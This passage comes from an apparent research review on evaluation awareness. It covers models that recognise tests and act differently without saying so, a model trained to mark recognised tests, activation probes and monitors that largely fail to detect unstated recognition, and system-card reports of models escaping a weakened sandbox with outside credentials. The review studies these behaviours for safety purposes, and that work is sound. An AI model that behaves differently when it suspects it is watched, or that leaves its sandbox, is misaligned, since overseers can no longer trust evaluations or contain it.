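| Model reasons first | About 70% | About 12% | Accompany nearly all the extra type hints |
| Model answers at once | About 25% | About 11% | Almost none |

The model nearly always stated what it had recognised when it could reason. Even when it had to answer immediately, it used type hints more than twice as often in evaluations, so it could act on the difference without writing about it.

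The researcher then took responses that mentioned evaluation and regenerated each one until the remark disappeared, up to 20 times. If the remark had caused the type hints, their rate should have fallen to the usual 10% or so. Instead, about half of the regenerated responses still had them, which works out at roughly 40% of all responses. That is well above the 25% for a model that doesn't reason.

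The likely explanation is that recognising a test can affect behaviour through the model's reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention the test. A model might write about professional coding standards, for example, because it has recognised an evaluation. The researcher estimates that of the 40%, about 10 percentage points are the ordinary rate of type hints, 15 come from recognition that affects behaviour directly, and 15 come from reasoning that never mentions a test. This split assumes that recognition has the same direct effect whether or not the model reasons.

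These proportions may not apply elsewhere. Most other wordings of the evaluation and deployment prompts produced a much weaker effect, even though none of the wordings had appeared in training.

### A model that marks its answers

To check a method for detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so, researchers need examples labelled by whether the model recognised the test. Knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark isn't enough, because the model may have taken it for an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) when it recognises a test, which provides the label.

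To stop the model from reasoning about tests or the sign, the researchers had another model remove that reasoning from responses that used the sign correctly. They then used supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to train the model to favour the edited responses over the originals. Additional preference pairs, in which the rejected response used the sign wrongly, kept the model from losing the habit of using the sign along with the reasoning. Remarks about an evaluator's intentions almost disappeared, but the model still remarked that a prompt looked like a test question in 17% of its MMLU responses.

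To check what the sign meant, the researchers changed the model's instructions. They also steered the model towards deployment, using a direction built from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts. The table shows how often the sign appeared when the instructions identified the model as one of the fictional X100 models that use the sign.

| Prompts | Nothing added | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is deployed | Told it is not an evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
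|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The sign responds strongly to statements about evaluation, so it isn't just a reaction to lettered options. Telling the model it was deployed made little difference on exam questions, perhaps because a deployed model can still receive a test. Steering almost eliminated the sign on harmful requests and ordinary chats but left it on most exam questions, so an evaluator who relied on steering to make this model treat exam questions as ordinary use would usually have failed. A single sentence in the instructions had a much larger effect than steering.

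The researchers then tried three kinds of methods for predicting from activations whether the sign would appear. They built them all on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the sign meant.

- They tested ten linear probes. Four came from contrasting prompts and six from the original model's reasoning, which a judge had labelled for remarks about tests.
- The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to write, using the average effect of a layer on the final output. The researchers compared the probability it gave to words about evaluation with that for words about deployment and other subjects, in 22 variants.
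- An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation that researchers insert into it. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment.

The methods worked best just before the model began to reason. The table gives their AUROC at that point for separating responses with the sign from those without it. BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and EvalAwareBench is a benchmark for evaluation awareness.

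| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from Hua and colleagues' prompts | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best probe, from remarks about tests | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best Jacobian Lens variant | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Best Activation Oracle variant | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

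None of the methods worked reliably, and even these figures overstate how well they worked. BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so a method can score well on BBH by picking up the wording. Without BBH, the medians for the best probe, lens and oracle fall to about 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. These medians also come from the best of many variants, some of which will score well by luck. The best variant of an untrained oracle, chosen the same way, reached a median of 0.580, so the training added little.

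Earlier probes succeeded at an easier task. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that, after training, also worked on real test and deployment prompts. Separating a collection of tests from a collection of real requests is easier than predicting which prompts within one collection a model will recognise as tests, because whole collections differ in topic, length and style. The Llama probes are still useful to test designers because they classified existing deception tests as test-like, even if they can't identify the responses in which the model noticed it was being tested.

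Another method, a logit monitor, uses the model's output probabilities to compute, at the end of each sentence of reasoning, how likely the model would be to write "The user might be testing" next. On Kimi K2.5, the monitor separated Fortress prompts from WildChat conversations with an AUROC of 0.79 using one response per prompt, while counting remarks about testing reached about 0.75 using 100 responses per prompt. Whether a response contained a remark explained 0.4% of the variation in its monitor score, while whether its prompt ever produced a remark explained 24.9%. Recognition therefore seems to depend mostly on the prompt, and whether the model states it seems to be a matter of chance. The Fortress and WildChat prompts came from different collections, so the marked model would be a harder and more informative test of the method, especially since its training suppressed such sentences.

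### How far the two models resemble natural cases

Donnelly and colleagues regard their model as an easy case in several respects, since it relies on obvious cues and openly marks its answers. Methods that fail here may well fail on a model that has never signalled that it recognises a test. But their model is harder in one way, because its training changed the network after the researchers had built their detectors. The direction for recognising a test may have moved, as it did in Olmo 3 during supervised fine-tuning. A developer examining its own model can avoid this problem by building a probe on the finished version.

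The failure could also come from the label. The sign correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not with its remarks about someone's intention to evaluate it (−0.09). On agentic tasks, the sign remained rare even when the instructions stated that the model was being evaluated. A detector that correctly found suspicion of an evaluator would therefore score poorly against this label.

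Both models learned their habits from documents that stated a rule explicitly, and the behavior it produced was trivial and easy to count. Test-sensitivity that arises naturally might involve no such rule. Training could have made a model slightly more careful in response to dozens of weak cues, without creating any single representation of a test for a probe to find. Success on either model would show that a method can work, but not that it would detect this kind of sensitivity.

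### What the newest system cards measure

Developers now report on evaluation awareness when they release models, but they measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers verbalised metagaming, which by definition excludes anything the model recognises but doesn't verbalise. In an update, OpenAI warned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

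Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 includes a capability level for stealth and situational awareness, which the company tracks as part of its work on misalignment. Because a capability level describes what a model can do, it would not show how often the model recognises a test without saying so, or whether this changes its behaviour.

Anthropic reports that steering Opus 4.6 to suppress its internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions in automated audits, with limited effects on other tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or wondering whether it is being tested may help it recognise misuse, including by real users. He thinks this should not be hard to test. One way would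 be to apply the same steering to replays of real attempts at misuse. If the model normally refuses these but complies when steered, then suspecting a test helps it refuse misuse in real use too. The steering reduced stated awareness much more than unstated awareness, so the results may understate how much recognising a test affects behaviour.

For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic compared the model's activations with its words, turn by turn. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, gives the results for the automated audits:

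| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the words only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Among the turns with clear signs of awareness, unstated awareness was far more common than stated awareness. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, but in nearly three-quarters of those the internal method found no clear sign of awareness. If the method missed unstated awareness equally often, the true rate would be about 24% of turns instead of 6.5%. This is only a rough illustration, because the method may also raise false alarms and the model may mention testing without much internal suspicion. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its measures are imperfect and that models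 may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a stricter measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's recognition of a test to a definite choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

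In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the source of those figures, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no indication of the direction or size of recognition's effect on the model's behaviour. A choice affected by recognition could be a refusal or just a more careful explanation. The judge's opinion that recognition shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than an experiment in which removing the recognition changes the choice.

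One test measures how often models escape from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated than earlier models did, and this greater awareness may have contributed to its better result. Greater awareness isn't necessary to do well on this test, however, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, with nearly the same awareness score in the audits as Mythos 5.1. Suppressing awareness in the sandbox scenarios themselves, with random directions as a control, would test more directly whether it affects the results.
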